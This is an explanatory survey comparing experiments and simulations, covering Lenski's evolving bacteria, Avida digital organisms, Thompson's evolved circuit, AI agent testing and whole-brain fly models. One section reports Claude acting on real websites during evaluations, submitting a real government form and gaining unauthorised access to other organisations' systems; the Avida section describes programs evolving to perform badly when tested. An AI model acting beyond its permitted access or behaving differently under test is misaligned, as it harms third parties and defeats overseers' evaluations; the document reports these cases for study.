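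In the program, changing the dilution did not change which traits helped the bacteria. In the real twofold treatment, selection favoured different traits. This affected the real bacteria whether or not anyone knew about it beforehand, but a programmer would have to know about it to include it in the program.

The same is true of the hundredfold rise in mutation rates. *Discovery of positive and purifying selection in metagenomic time series* set a normal rate in one simulated scenario and a rate a hundred times higher in another. A programmer could instead let the rate evolve, but she would have to decide how often repair genes break and how much difference that makes.

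Mary Morgan thought this pointed to a general difference. She argued that a model can surprise its builder, but only an experiment can also *confound* her, because the builder set the limits on what the model could do. Parke replies that builders don't always know everything about their own models, and that even when they do, they have to run them to find out what the rules lead to. In one well-known program, imaginary agents move around a grid looking for sugar. A few simple rules for each agent produce migrations and unequal wealth, and it is surprising that such simple rules are enough. Parke accepts that studying a material system probably gives researchers a better chance of finding unknown mechanisms at the level of molecules or individuals. The twofold dilution supports that concession, since rerunning the program would never have revealed what was wrong with it.

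### Two conclusions from the same bacteria

Researchers have used the bacteria in Lenski's flasks to draw conclusions about populations elsewhere. Parke compares two of these conclusions to argue against the materiality thesis, the view that experiments have an advantage over simulations because they share material with the systems they are used to study.

The first concerns mutation rates. Paul Sniegowski, Lenski and a colleague suggested in 1997 that damaged DNA repair genes might also spread alongside helpful mutations in disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. The flasks contain *E. coli*, and *Salmonella* is a close relative, so the laboratory bacteria and those outside probably have similar repair machinery. The inference depends on what the organisms are, which is consistent with the thesis.

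Some palaeontologists had argued from fossils that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. In one flask, average cell size held steady for 300 generations, grew by more than 25 per cent in the next 100, and then held steady for another 300. Santiago Elena, Vaughn Cooper and Lenski proposed in 1996 that a rare helpful mutation causes such a jump when it spreads through the population.

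A mutation spreading at a steady rate can produce a sudden change in a population's average. If a mutant starts as one cell in a million and gains 10 per cent on its rivals every generation, it takes about 97 generations to reach 1 per cent of the population, and nobody measuring the average would notice it during that time. It then goes from 1 per cent to 99 per cent in about 96 more generations.

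Elena and his colleagues thought that the same process might explain some sudden changes in the fossil record, if the population had used up its existing useful variation and helpful mutations were so rare that they came one at a time. Neither condition is specific to bacteria, so the target could be snails, horses or any other population that meets both. It is therefore unclear how one would measure the target's material likeness to *E. coli*.

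The flasks are the same physical system in both cases, but shared material helps to justify only the first conclusion. Parke infers that a conclusion drawn from a material system is not necessarily justified by the system's material. She also says that calling a study an experiment or a simulation does not by itself show how strong its conclusions are. To judge that, one has to ask whether the object has the features that matter to the question.

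### Whether the flasks become a simulation

Parke considers three ways to classify the two uses. Both could be experiments, since both rely on real bacteria in a laboratory. The first could be an experiment and the second a simulation, because in the second the bacteria stand for something quite unlike them. Or both could be simulations, if a laboratory organism is a kind of physical model. She thinks the choice doesn't affect the strength of either inference.

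How the bacteria are used affects how one describes what is happening in the flasks. In the wide sense of simulation, bacteria that stand for extinct snails simulate them, as the ecologist's terrarium simulates a forest floor. But this use changes only the target. Mutations still arise and spread in the flasks, and the cells really do get bigger. Elena and his colleagues ran an experiment on evolving bacteria, then used its result as a model of other populations. Mauger reports that Lenski calls the flasks "a model system of evolution" and says he never designed them to resemble the conditions in which *E. coli* lives in nature.

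Defenders of the materiality thesis could reply that Parke reads "material" too narrowly, since Guala wrote of shared material causes and not only of shared stuff. Bacteria and snails both inherit DNA, which mutates, and in both some variants leave more descendants than others. On this view, the fossil inference also rests on a material likeness, though a more general one. This is a fair reading of Guala, but it makes the thesis much less informative. The fossil argument uses only inheritance, rare improvements and competition, so it would work equally well if snails stored their genes in some other molecule.

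They could also say that the fossil inference is weaker than the one about *Salmonella*, as the thesis predicts. Parke does not judge how good either inference is, so her argument leaves this open. The fossil inference does look weaker, but mostly because of the difference in timescale. For an animal that breeds once a year, the two pauses and the jump in cell size would take 700 years, which is too short to show up in most rocks, whereas the pauses that the palaeontologists wanted to explain can last for millions of years. Using snails in the laboratory would not solve this problem. Solving it would take a reason to think that helpful mutations were far rarer in the fossil species than in the flasks.

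A more modest version of the thesis is that experiments on the right material are usually the better choice. Parke largely accepts this where people know little about the target. She would rather test a new mixture of drugs on mice or volunteers than on a simulated body. But chemists understand some molecules so well that they can calculate how replacing one atom will change the angles between bonds, and she thinks an experiment would not give them a better answer. Other studies use simulations because real populations are hard to control and measure. Thomas Keller and colleagues wanted to know which processes make simple theories of mutation fail when mutation rates are high. They did not intend their program to represent any actual organism, but it let them control and measure things that would be very hard to track in bacteria.

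Parke's argument therefore counts against a general rule that experiments are better, but real bacteria still had an advantage in the twofold dilution. That advantage carries over to another population only if it shares whatever the researchers have overlooked. Wild *E. coli* may well share unknown details of DNA repair with the bacteria in the flasks, but an extinct snail is much less likely to. For the fossil question, a good program that met the same two conditions might do nearly as well. The flasks would still add evidence that a real population can change in jumps when nobody has chosen the size or timing of its mutations.

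## Evolution in software and on a chip

The argument from Lenski's bacteria to the fossil record does not depend on DNA, so a population inside a computer could also meet its conditions. People disagree about whether such a population would be evolving or only representing evolution.

Computers carry out some processes and only simulate others. A program that alphabetizes a list of names really sorts them, because sorting concerns the order of the items, not the paper or memory that holds them. But a program that calculates how a rod heats up doesn't heat a rod. People use the word "artificial" both for real instances of a thing, such as artificial light, and for imitations, such as artificial flowers.

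Whether a computer can carry out evolution, as it can sort a list, or only simulate it, as it simulates heating, depends on what evolution requires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote in 2002 that evolution occurs wherever things replicate, the copies vary, and some variants do better than others in competition. If he is right, living cells are only one way to meet these requirements.

Researchers in *artificial life*, a field that took shape in the late 1980s, distinguish between strong and weak versions. Strong artificial life aims to make real organisms out of software, while weak artificial life imitates features of living things to understand them. Thomas Ray took the strong view of his program Tierra, in which short pieces of code competed for memory and processor time. An intermediate position is that a population of programs might really evolve without being alive.

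### Programs that copy themselves

Avida is software that runs a population of small programs, which its users call digital organisms. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Richard Lenski, the computer scientist Charles Ofria, the philosopher Robert Pennock and the physicist Christoph Adami used it to study how complex abilities evolve.

Each digital organism is a loop of instructions, of which there are 26 kinds. The ancestor had 50 instructions: it needed 15 to copy itself efficiently, one instruction at a time, and the other 35 did nothing.

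Avida is programmed to make copying errors. In this study, each copied instruction had a 0.25 per cent chance of changing into another. Each new program also had a 5 per cent chance of gaining an instruction and a 5 per cent chance of losing one. The ancestor had 50 instructions, so its offspring averaged 50 × 0.0025 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.225 mutations each.

The programs occupied a grid with room for 3,600. Each new program replaced either its parent or one of the parent's eight neighbours, so programs that copied themselves quickly tended to fill the grid with their descendants. How fast a program copied itself depended on how many steps copying took and on its share of processor time, which Lenski and colleagues call "energy".

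A program could get more processor time by performing logic operations on numbers that Avida supplied. Only one of the 26 instructions, nand, is a logic operation. It compares two strings of bits and writes a 0 where both have a 1, and a 1 everywhere else, so 1100 and 1010 give 0111. The researchers rewarded nine operations. The hardest was EQU, which writes a 1 wherever the two strings match, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001.

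EQU takes at least five nands, along with instructions that read the strings, hold them and output the result. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. But some of the simpler operations perform part of the computation. For example, four nands are enough for XOR, which writes a 1 wherever the strings differ, and a fifth nand can turn that result into EQU.

The reward for an operation was 2ⁿ, where n is the smallest number of nands it needs. An operation that needed one nand doubled a program's processor time, and EQU multiplied it by 32. Rewards for different operations multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine got more than 33 million times as much processor time as one of the same length that performed none.

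### How a complex function evolved

Lenski and colleagues started 50 populations from the same ancestor. The populations differed only in the random numbers that produced their mutations, and each ran for about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations. EQU evolved in 23 of them.

In another 50 populations, the researchers rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved, even though these populations produced about 21 million different programs on average, compared with about 12 million in the first set.

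The researchers also tested whether any particular simpler operation was essential for EQU to evolve. They withheld the reward for one or two of the eight simpler operations, which can be done in 36 ways, and ran ten populations for each. EQU evolved in 124 of the 360 populations, or 34 per cent, compared with 46 per cent in the first set, a difference that could be due to chance. It evolved at least once in each of the 36 cases, so it needed some useful intermediate steps but no particular one.

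Because Avida can record every mutation, the researchers could trace each complete line of descent. In one population, EQU appeared at the 111th change from the ancestor. Of these changes, 45 were helpful, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful. The 110th destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND, one of the simplest operations, and cut its fitness by more than half. But when the researchers reversed that change in the first program to perform EQU, the program could no longer perform EQU. Disabling any one of 35 of that program's 60 instructions also destroyed EQU.

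Some opponents of evolution argue that a feature with many indispensable parts could not have evolved gradually. The experiment is a counterexample if the claim is about every evolving system, but it doesn't show that useful intermediate steps existed for any particular organ, such as the eye. Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to complain that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function, EQU, that programs could build from simpler useful ones. They reply that evolutionary theory requires such simpler functions, and that EQU never evolved when they weren't useful. This is a good answer if the aim was to test the theory's logic, but biologists still need evidence from animals to learn how eyes evolved.

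### An instance or a model

Pennock told Discover (2005) that "Avida is not a simulation of evolution; it is an instance of it". He reasoned that the programs replicate, mutate and compete, so natural selection really happens among them. *Introduction to digital evolution*, an encyclopedia article on artificial life, points out that nobody would call evolution in plants a simulation of evolution in animals.

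One can test Pennock's claim by reading the bits differently. In Avida, a string of bits makes the computer produce another string like it, and some strings become common because of what their instructions do. The same strings would become common even if someone read the bits as musical notes.

By Dennett's standard, even a program that compares cattle-breeding schemes may contain some real evolution, because it copies, alters and selects stored genomes. But only the data evolve, and the run does not increase any real cow's milk yield. A user could interpret the same run as a record of maize instead of cattle. The program also needs a rule for how much each gene adds to the milk yield. In Avida, the researchers set the reward for each operation, but they did not specify which mutations would help. Whether a mutation helps depends on what the altered program does when it runs.

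In *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007), Pennock argues that a simulation always captures some relevant property of its target and omits another, and that people's purposes determine which properties are relevant. On this view, Avida, a system of self-copying programs, can be both a real case of evolution and a simulation of evolution in living things. This seems right, although a researcher's purpose affects only what the programs stand for, not whether they copy themselves.

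Critics object that the researchers made up both the organisms and their world. The researchers wrote the ancestor, chose the 26 instructions, set the mutation rate and decided how much to reward each operation. Steve Talbott complained, in a reply to Adami reprinted in the Nature Institute's *Digital Evolution*, that Adami did not even claim that the parameters of his digital organisms matched those of real organisms. The philosopher Huneman argues more generally that simulations in evolutionary biology can provide only candidate explanations of real patterns, because a simulation isolates a process that in nature is mixed with many others.

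These are good reasons not to apply Avida's results directly to animals, but they don't show that its programs fail to evolve. The maize and the bacteria evolved even though the Illinois breeders decided which maize to plant and Lenski chose what his bacteria would eat. TeachEngineering's *Introduction to Digital Evolution Handout & Tutorial* describes Avida and its classroom version as "instances of evolution in a model environment", which seems accurate. Biological viruses evolve while relying on cells they did not build, so the Avida programs' reliance on a processor they did not build doesn't rule out evolution either.

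The objection is stronger against some of Avida's biological vocabulary. "Energy" in Avida means processor time, and "metabolism" means taking in numbers and outputting others. Neither involves the chemistry the words suggest. Pennock himself said in 2005 that the programs didn't quite have a metabolism yet, though The New Atlantis reports that he found it increasingly hard to doubt that they were alive. The programs are alive if evolving is enough, but not if life also requires a body that uses matter and energy to maintain itself, and running Avida can't show which definition is better.

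### Programs that performed worse when tested

Ofria once tried to stop an Avida population from adapting. Parke explains that Ofria and his colleagues wanted to study a population that would accumulate only neutral and harmful mutations. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system ran a copy of the mutant in a separate test environment and measured how fast it replicated. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system removed it from the population.

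Replication rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment always supplied the same numbers, while the main environment supplied varying ones. Some mutants had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's numbers. They survived because they did badly in the test, and then replicated faster in the main population.

The test removed fast mutants unless their behaviour depended on the numbers they received, so it selected for that dependence. Ofria told Discover that the programs would "play dead", but this did not require any notion of a test or wish to survive it.

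Ofria then used the same random mix of numbers in the test as in the main environment, but replication rates still rose. Some programs performed a rewarded operation only some of the time. A program that performed it half the time had an even chance of looking no better than its parent in the test, and if it survived, it could still gain from the operation later. He solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the main population and removing any program that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

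### Whether software can confound its makers

Ofria's difficulties confused him for a time and made him reconsider what his test was measuring, so they seem to be a counterexample to Morgan's claim that only experiments can confound researchers.

Parke uses this case against Morgan, but she doesn't think a researcher's confusion should decide whether a study is an experiment or a simulation. If it did, the same study could be an experiment for one group and a simulation for another. She looks instead at the source of surprises. Some are *unexpected behaviours*, which arise as a system runs, such as the avoidance of Ofria's test or the rise in mutation rates among Lenski's bacteria. Others come from *hidden mechanisms*, which existed before the study began. When Barbara McClintock discovered that genes in maize can move from one place on a chromosome to another, she found a mechanism that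 nobody had put there or known about.

Programs can also contain hidden mechanisms of a sort. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulated world. To save computing time, their software took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots with very few cells evolved, and they sank slightly into the ground between steps. The software then pushed them out with enough force to make them vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Like the cooling of the rod to −100 degrees, this movement came from a fault in the simulation and was not evidence of how real robots behave.

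The philosopher Adrian Currie argued in 2018 that experiments and simulations can both produce useful surprises. Experiments do so by testing ideas against new observations, and simulations by combining different parts of what people already know. The combined result can conflict with people's expectations even if they already accepted each part.

Ofria's case fits this description well. He knew that the test supplied the same numbers every time and that selection favours whatever survives, but he had not put the two together. Morgan could reply that Ofria could trace the result back to his own set-up. However, if Avida's programs really evolve, he also learned something about an evolving population, namely that removing every mutant that does well in a test does not always stop adaptation.

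Beisbart's over-control argument still applies, because the starting programs, the rules and the random numbers together implied what would happen. A calculation can refute a general claim in the same way, by producing a counterexample nobody had thought of. McClintock discovered an unknown fact about DNA in maize, which Ofria could not have done in Avida. Morgan's distinction therefore holds for mechanisms in the material world, but it doesn't show that software can never confound the people who wrote it.

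### A circuit that depended on its chip

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to design an electronic circuit, and tested every candidate on a physical chip. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the chip as a grid of small cells that a computer can reconfigure by loading a string of bits. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, which took 1,800 bits to specify.

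The circuit had to tell apart two tones, one at 1,000 cycles per second and the other at 10,000. Ideally, its output would be a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. Thompson gave it no clock to time the tones with. A signal takes less than 5 nanoseconds to pass through a cell, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds, and many people thought the task was impossible.

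A desktop computer began with 50 random strings of bits. It loaded each string onto the chip, fed in ten half-second bursts, each of one of two tones, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the tones. It then produced the next 50 strings from the current ones, favouring high scorers. It often combined two parents, and it changed about three bits in each new string. At five seconds per circuit, testing 5,000 generations took about two weeks. From around generation 4,100, Thompson could see no faults in the best circuit's output.

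To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson traced the connections and found that only about half of the cells and wires had a connected path to the output. He also held cells at a constant value to see whether the circuit still worked, and found that it needed only 32 of them. To his surprise, some of these had no connected path to the output. One cell's output was not connected to anything, yet holding it constant badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

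A simulation of the circuit's logic would not have shown this. Each simulated cell turns 0s and 1s into other 0s and 1s and passes them along its connections, so a cell with no path to the output cannot affect it. The real circuit relied on physical effects beneath the data abstraction layer, the level at which engineers group voltages into bits. Designers normally restrict a circuit so that they can ignore those effects, but evolution had no such restriction. Thompson wrote that the gates were "not being used to 'do' logic", and some of the circuits along the way produced voltage patterns that a digital designer would have found absurd.

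The circuit also depended on its temperature and its place on the chip. It worked perfectly across the range of about 10 degrees Celsius in which it had evolved. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 degrees with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 by opening the laboratory windows, the output became unsteady. When he loaded the same bits onto another part of the chip, the circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent. Another circuit from the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score in the new location, and a further 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

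A more detailed simulation could include heat and the interactions between unconnected cells, but only if its programmer knew how strong these effects were on that particular chip. Thompson did not need to know, which is the advantage Roush claims for experiments. Using a physical chip also limited what he could conclude, because a circuit that worked in one corner of the chip did not work equally well in another.

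An Avida run should produce the same programs on another reliable computer that follows the same rules and uses the same starting programs and random numbers, because their evolution depends on how bits change and not on the voltages that carry them. One can therefore ignore the hardware's physics when explaining why a program spread in Avida, but not when explaining how Thompson's circuit told the tones apart.

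### Testing real programs in simulated surroundings

A program can also be the object of a test in work unrelated to evolution. Developers often test an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks, in a mock environment such as a copy of a website. The agent is real even though its surroundings are simulated, so the developers are experimenting on the agent itself, not on a model of it. To predict how it will behave on real websites, they also need a reason to think it will behave there as it did on the copy. That assumption can fail, as it did with Ofria's programs, which behaved differently when they received the test's numbers.

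The surroundings may also be partly real. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its AI model Claude acted on real websites, with what Anthropic calls minimal impact. In one case, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. A month earlier, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had described four tests in which Claude's instructions presented the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access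 in all its internal evaluations, which makes them safer but less like real use.

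## Computer models of whole brains

Neuroscientists run programs in simulated surroundings, such as a model of a fly's brain in a simulated fly's body. They usually do this to learn about living flies, whereas developers who test an AI agent on a copy of a website want to learn about the agent itself. Some of these brain models calculate the activity of more than a hundred thousand cells, although the calculation for each cell is simple enough to do by hand.

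### One model neuron

The inside of a neuron, or nerve cell, is normally at a lower voltage than its surroundings. Signals from other neurons raise or lower this voltage. If it rises far enough, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, towards other neurons. It passes signals to them at junctions called synapses.

The *leaky integrate-and-fire* model treats a neuron as a single voltage, which the program updates at each time step:

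new voltage = old voltage + (time step ÷ time constant) × (resting voltage − old voltage + input)

Suppose a neuron rests at −65 millivolts (mV), fires at −50 mV and has a time constant of 20 milliseconds, which sets how quickly it responds. It receives a steady input worth 20 mV, which would eventually hold it at −45 mV if it never fired. A program that advances in steps of 1 millisecond moves the voltage a twentieth of the remaining distance towards −45 mV at each step. The voltage goes from −65 to −64, then to −63.05. After 27 steps it is at −50.01, just short of the threshold. After 28 it is at −49.76, so the program records a spike and sets the voltage back to −65.

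A stronger input, worth 30 mV, makes the neuron fire after 14 steps. An input worth 14 mV never makes it fire, because the voltage settles at −51 mV. The model is "leaky" because the voltage drifts back to −65 mV when the input stops.

In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fly brain in which a neuron fires when its voltage rises 7 mV above rest. Each spike adds 0.275 mV to the receiving neuron's input for every excitatory synapse (one that raises the voltage) between the two cells, and this input fades within milliseconds. A resting neuron therefore fires if spikes reach it through at least 162 excitatory synapses at the same moment. With fewer, its voltage rises and then falls back to rest.

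The program stores a voltage and an input for each neuron and a strength for each connection. The strength is negative if the connection is inhibitory. The voltages and inputs change as the program runs, but the connections stay the same unless the programmer adds a rule for learning.

This leaves out most of what goes on in a living neuron. The modeled cell has no shape and no channels to let charged atoms through its membrane. The model also omits hormones and other chemicals that change how whole circuits respond, glia (the brain's other main type of cell), the electric fields around neurons, and the growth of new connections. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, say that nobody yet knows which details missing from brain models matter.

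The −50 is only a stored number, like the temperatures in the rod program, and someone could read it as the temperature of a freezer.

People build brain models to predict neural activity, to reproduce behaviour or, more ambitiously, to reproduce a mind. These aims need different tests, since a program could walk like a fly without having anything like a fly's brain.

### Predicting neural activity

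Most models of whole brains start from a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which. Researchers cut a dead animal's brain into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the mistakes, which took 33 person-years for the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, according to Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

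The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped its nervous system about ten times. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have recorded only about half of those neurons at once, and that signals in living worms don't spread as the wiring would suggest. Even a complete map of the worm's nervous system has not been enough to predict its activity.

Models of the fly have done better in some tests. One team built a network from 64 types of neuron in the fly's visual system, connected as they are in the fly, and trained it to detect motion in videos. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the network then predicted how neurons in real flies had responded to the same videos in earlier studies. Shiu's model, which had no such training, predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on flies confirmed most of its predictions.

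In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues tested how much the wiring alone could explain in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They used a map of one female fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, with 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses. They kept all of Shiu's settings. After writing down what would count as success, they stimulated 15 pathways whose effects in living flies are known. They repeated each test on a shuffled network, in which every neuron kept the same number of connections but had different partners. A pathway passed only if it worked in the original network and failed in the shuffled one.

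Seven pathways passed. For example, sugar-sensing neurons activated a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and bitter-sensing neurons suppressed this response. The sugar result is weaker evidence than it looks because Shiu's team had chosen the strength of a synapse in their own model so that sugar would activate that neuron. The bitter result is more impressive because Minnick and colleagues had expected that test to fail.

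Four pathways failed, and the other four worked only under special conditions or gave results that were hard to interpret. In a living fly, the neuron that triggers an escape jump acts on the jumping muscles partly through gap junctions, which let current flow directly between cells. The map doesn't include gap junctions, so the signal did not get through in the model until the researchers added a connection by hand.

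The model's response to smells was also wrong. In living flies, a smell activates 5 to 10 per cent of the Kenyon cells, neurons that flies use to learn about smells. In the model, it activated 68 per cent of them, and they kept firing after the smell had gone. Minnick and colleagues brought the typical figure down to about 7 per cent by cutting the strength of one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original value. They chose that value to match living flies, so the match is not a test of the model.

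The largest detailed model of a mouse's cortex, the outer layer of its brain, has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo (2025). Researchers there and at the Allen Institute in Seattle ran the model on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. According to the Allen Institute, each model neuron has many compartments, each with its own voltage, and the program calculates the flow of ions.

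These neurons are far more realistic than the fly model's, but their wiring is less certain. The modellers had to infer most of the connections, because the largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has mapped in such detail is a cubic millimetre containing about 120,000 neurons. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that the work showed that such simulations are technically feasible, but that this "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

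### Reproducing behaviour

A brain model needs a body to reproduce behaviour, because an animal's movements change what it senses. In BAAIWorm, a model of *C. elegans*, a simulated environment stimulates the sensory neurons, and the motor neurons contract simulated muscles. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a complete copy of the worm's nervous system.

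In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and then ate. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal". He said it had 91 per cent "behavior accuracy" but did not explain how the company had measured this.

Two days later, Eon Systems published a technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Its engineers had combined Shiu's brain model with an existing model of a fly's body that has 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sent sensory signals to the brain model and read the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands down from the brain. A fly has more than a thousand such neurons. For example, one type of neuron set the walking speed and two others set the direction. Separate controllers,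 trained to imitate real flies, then moved the legs. The simulated fly also had a model of the visual system, but Eon described its activity as "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly affected the behaviour.

The video therefore shows that some of the fly's wiring can trigger a suitable action at a suitable time, but not that it can produce walking. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body model like this could make even random signals look like fly behaviour.

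A group led by the biologist Bing Wen Brunton showed that a simulated fly's body can walk without a model of a fly's brain. They connected the body to a model of a worm's nervous system and trained a network between the two by rewarding fly-like walking. Brunton's group called the result a "digital sphinx", according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley said researchers should check whether a randomly connected network could produce the same behaviour.

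This criticism is strongest when training shapes the link between brain and body, because the training can make up for a brain model that contributes little. Eon says it set its links to the brain by hand, though it used trained controllers for walking. Minnick and colleagues trained neither the links nor the walking controllers, and they ran the kind of check Cowley recommends. They released 20 simulated flies, which differed only in their random inputs and starting states, into nine arenas with 32 odour sources behind walls. The flies reached 95 per cent of the sources with the original wiring and 18 per cent with shuffled wiring.

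The wiring clearly mattered, but less than these figures suggest. The researchers wrote the rule for turning, which multiplies the difference in smell between the fly's left and right by a number from the network. That number is positive for approach and negative for avoidance. In a smaller test with three sources, flies with shuffled wiring found only 3 per cent of them. When the researchers set the network's number to a fixed value by hand, the same flies found 85 per cent. The network therefore helped the flies find the smell mainly by determining whether they approached it, while the researchers' rule steered them.

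When Minnick and colleagues switched off their turning rule and stimulated steering neurons in an otherwise quiet network, the simulated fly turned away from the stimulated side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. Adding background activity fully corrected this for only one of the two types of neuron. The researchers think these neurons steer partly by reducing existing activity, so they can't work properly in a silent network.

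### "Uploading" a mind

Zanichelli and colleagues use "simulation" more narrowly than most people do. They call a model a simulation if it matches what a system does, whether or not it works in the same way. An *emulation* must also reproduce the internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might write just as the diarist did, but if asked about a childhood event the diary didn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would recall the event or report having no memory of it.

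"Upload" is a stronger term, implying that a particular animal's mind now runs on a computer. Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advised Eon, said he had told the company not to use the word without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

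The argument returned in September, after the release of a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Google Research, which worked on the map, says it contains over 166,000 neurons. People soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault examined how these worked and wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". The creator of one fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber admitted that the fly had trained on a single track and could not play others.

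Critics have suggested better evidence than a video. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks whether Eon's model has the patch of activity that tracks a real fly's direction by moving around a ring of neurons as the fly turns. The Carboncopies Foundation asks whether an upload carries an individual's memories.

Someone could test whether a brain model preserves a memory by teaching a fly to avoid a smell, mapping its brain and checking whether a model built from the map avoids the smell too. But flies learn to avoid smells by weakening certain synapses. If this weakening doesn't change the number of synapses, a model that sets the strength of each connection by counting synapses will lack the memory, even if the count is accurate.

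Minnick and colleagues instead added a learning rule to their model and trained it once it was running. All 20 simulated flies approached a smell before training, and none did afterwards. But with the original wiring, the flies also learned to avoid the smell when the researchers gave the training signal alone. The researchers had to correct the model's exaggerated response to smells so that the flies would learn only when the smell and the signal came together.

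Researchers have tested whether current models reproduce neural activity and behaviour, but not whether they reproduce a mind. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu and Arkhipov, leave consciousness and personality out of their review. They rated existing models on ten other features, and none scored highly on all of them. Andregg says nobody knows what the fly experiences, while Mineault says virtual fly brains are not conscious. The pathway and smell tests could not settle that disagreement, because it depends on what consciousness requires.

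### Ordinary and neuromorphic chips

An ordinary computer keeps the voltages of its model neurons in memory, fetches them, calculates new values and writes them back. A connection between two neurons is an entry in a table. *Neuromorphic* chips are laid out more like a brain. Intel's Loihi 2 has many small processing units, each with its own memory, and they send one another messages when a model neuron fires. This can save time and energy because most neurons are silent most of the time. But the chip is still digital, and each unit updates the stored numbers of many neurons.

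A team ran a fly connectome on Loihi 2 in 2025. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a model with 166,700 neurons on one reconfigurable chip of the same general type as Adrian Thompson's. The fly model, unlike Thompson's evolved circuit, uses the chip as ordinary digital hardware, so another chip of the same design should produce the same spikes.

In an analogue neuromorphic chip, each model neuron can be a separate circuit with a real voltage that rises and leaks away. A capacitor stores charge, and a resistor lets it drain. The voltage across the capacitor obeys

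RC × dV/dt = resting voltage − V + RI

where R is the resistance, C is the capacitance and I is the incoming current. This is the equation that the program follows in small steps, with RC as the time constant and RI as the input. A resistor of 10,000 ohms and a capacitor of 2 millionths of a farad give a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A current of 2 millionths of an amp is then worth 20 mV, and the voltage climbs from −65 to −50 mV in 27.7 milliseconds. The program took 28 only because it moved in whole steps. Analogue chips use much smaller components and can run far faster than real neurons.

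This is analogue simulation, like using sound in a fluid to represent light near a black hole. The circuit has a real voltage, whereas the program's −50 only represents one. However, electrons carry the circuit's current, while a neuron's current comes from ions crossing a membrane through channels that drugs and hormones can affect. Neither the circuit nor the program includes that chemistry, so the circuit's real voltage doesn't make it better at predicting how a drug would affect a fly.

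## The argument from the simulated storm

Nobody has accurately simulated even a fly's brain. If someone did accurately simulate a human brain, many people would still deny that the simulation had a mind, on the grounds that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet.

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known version of this argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Nobody thinks that a computer simulation of a fire will burn down the neighbourhood, he wrote, or that a simulation of a rainstorm will leave us all drenched. So why would anyone think that a simulation of understanding understands anything? He held that people who do think so confuse simulating a thing with duplicating it, and that it would be the same mistake with pain or love. One can set out the argument like this:

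1. Simulating a thing on a computer does not produce that thing. A simulated storm, for example, leaves everything dry.
2. A mind is like a storm in this respect.
3. Therefore, a simulated mind is not a mind.

Searle used the storm to explain why the idea of a mind in a computer "ought to have seemed suspicious in the first place", but his main argument was the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His answers read like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them. He does everything that a computer running the same program would do, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. If Searle was right, the Chinese room gives a reason, which the storm alone does not, to think that simulating a mind is like simulating a storm.

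Searle considered brains to be machines that think, and allowed that an artificial machine with the same causal powers might think too. But he thought a program could no more produce understanding than a simulation of lactation could produce milk.

Daniel Dennett (1978) had used the same example two years earlier for a different purpose. While imagining how one might write a program that feels pain, he remarked that nobody would expect to get wet near a good simulation of a hurricane. He thought philosophers had misunderstood what simulations are for, since a model doesn't have to be indistinguishable from the thing it models.

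### Sums, routes and proofs

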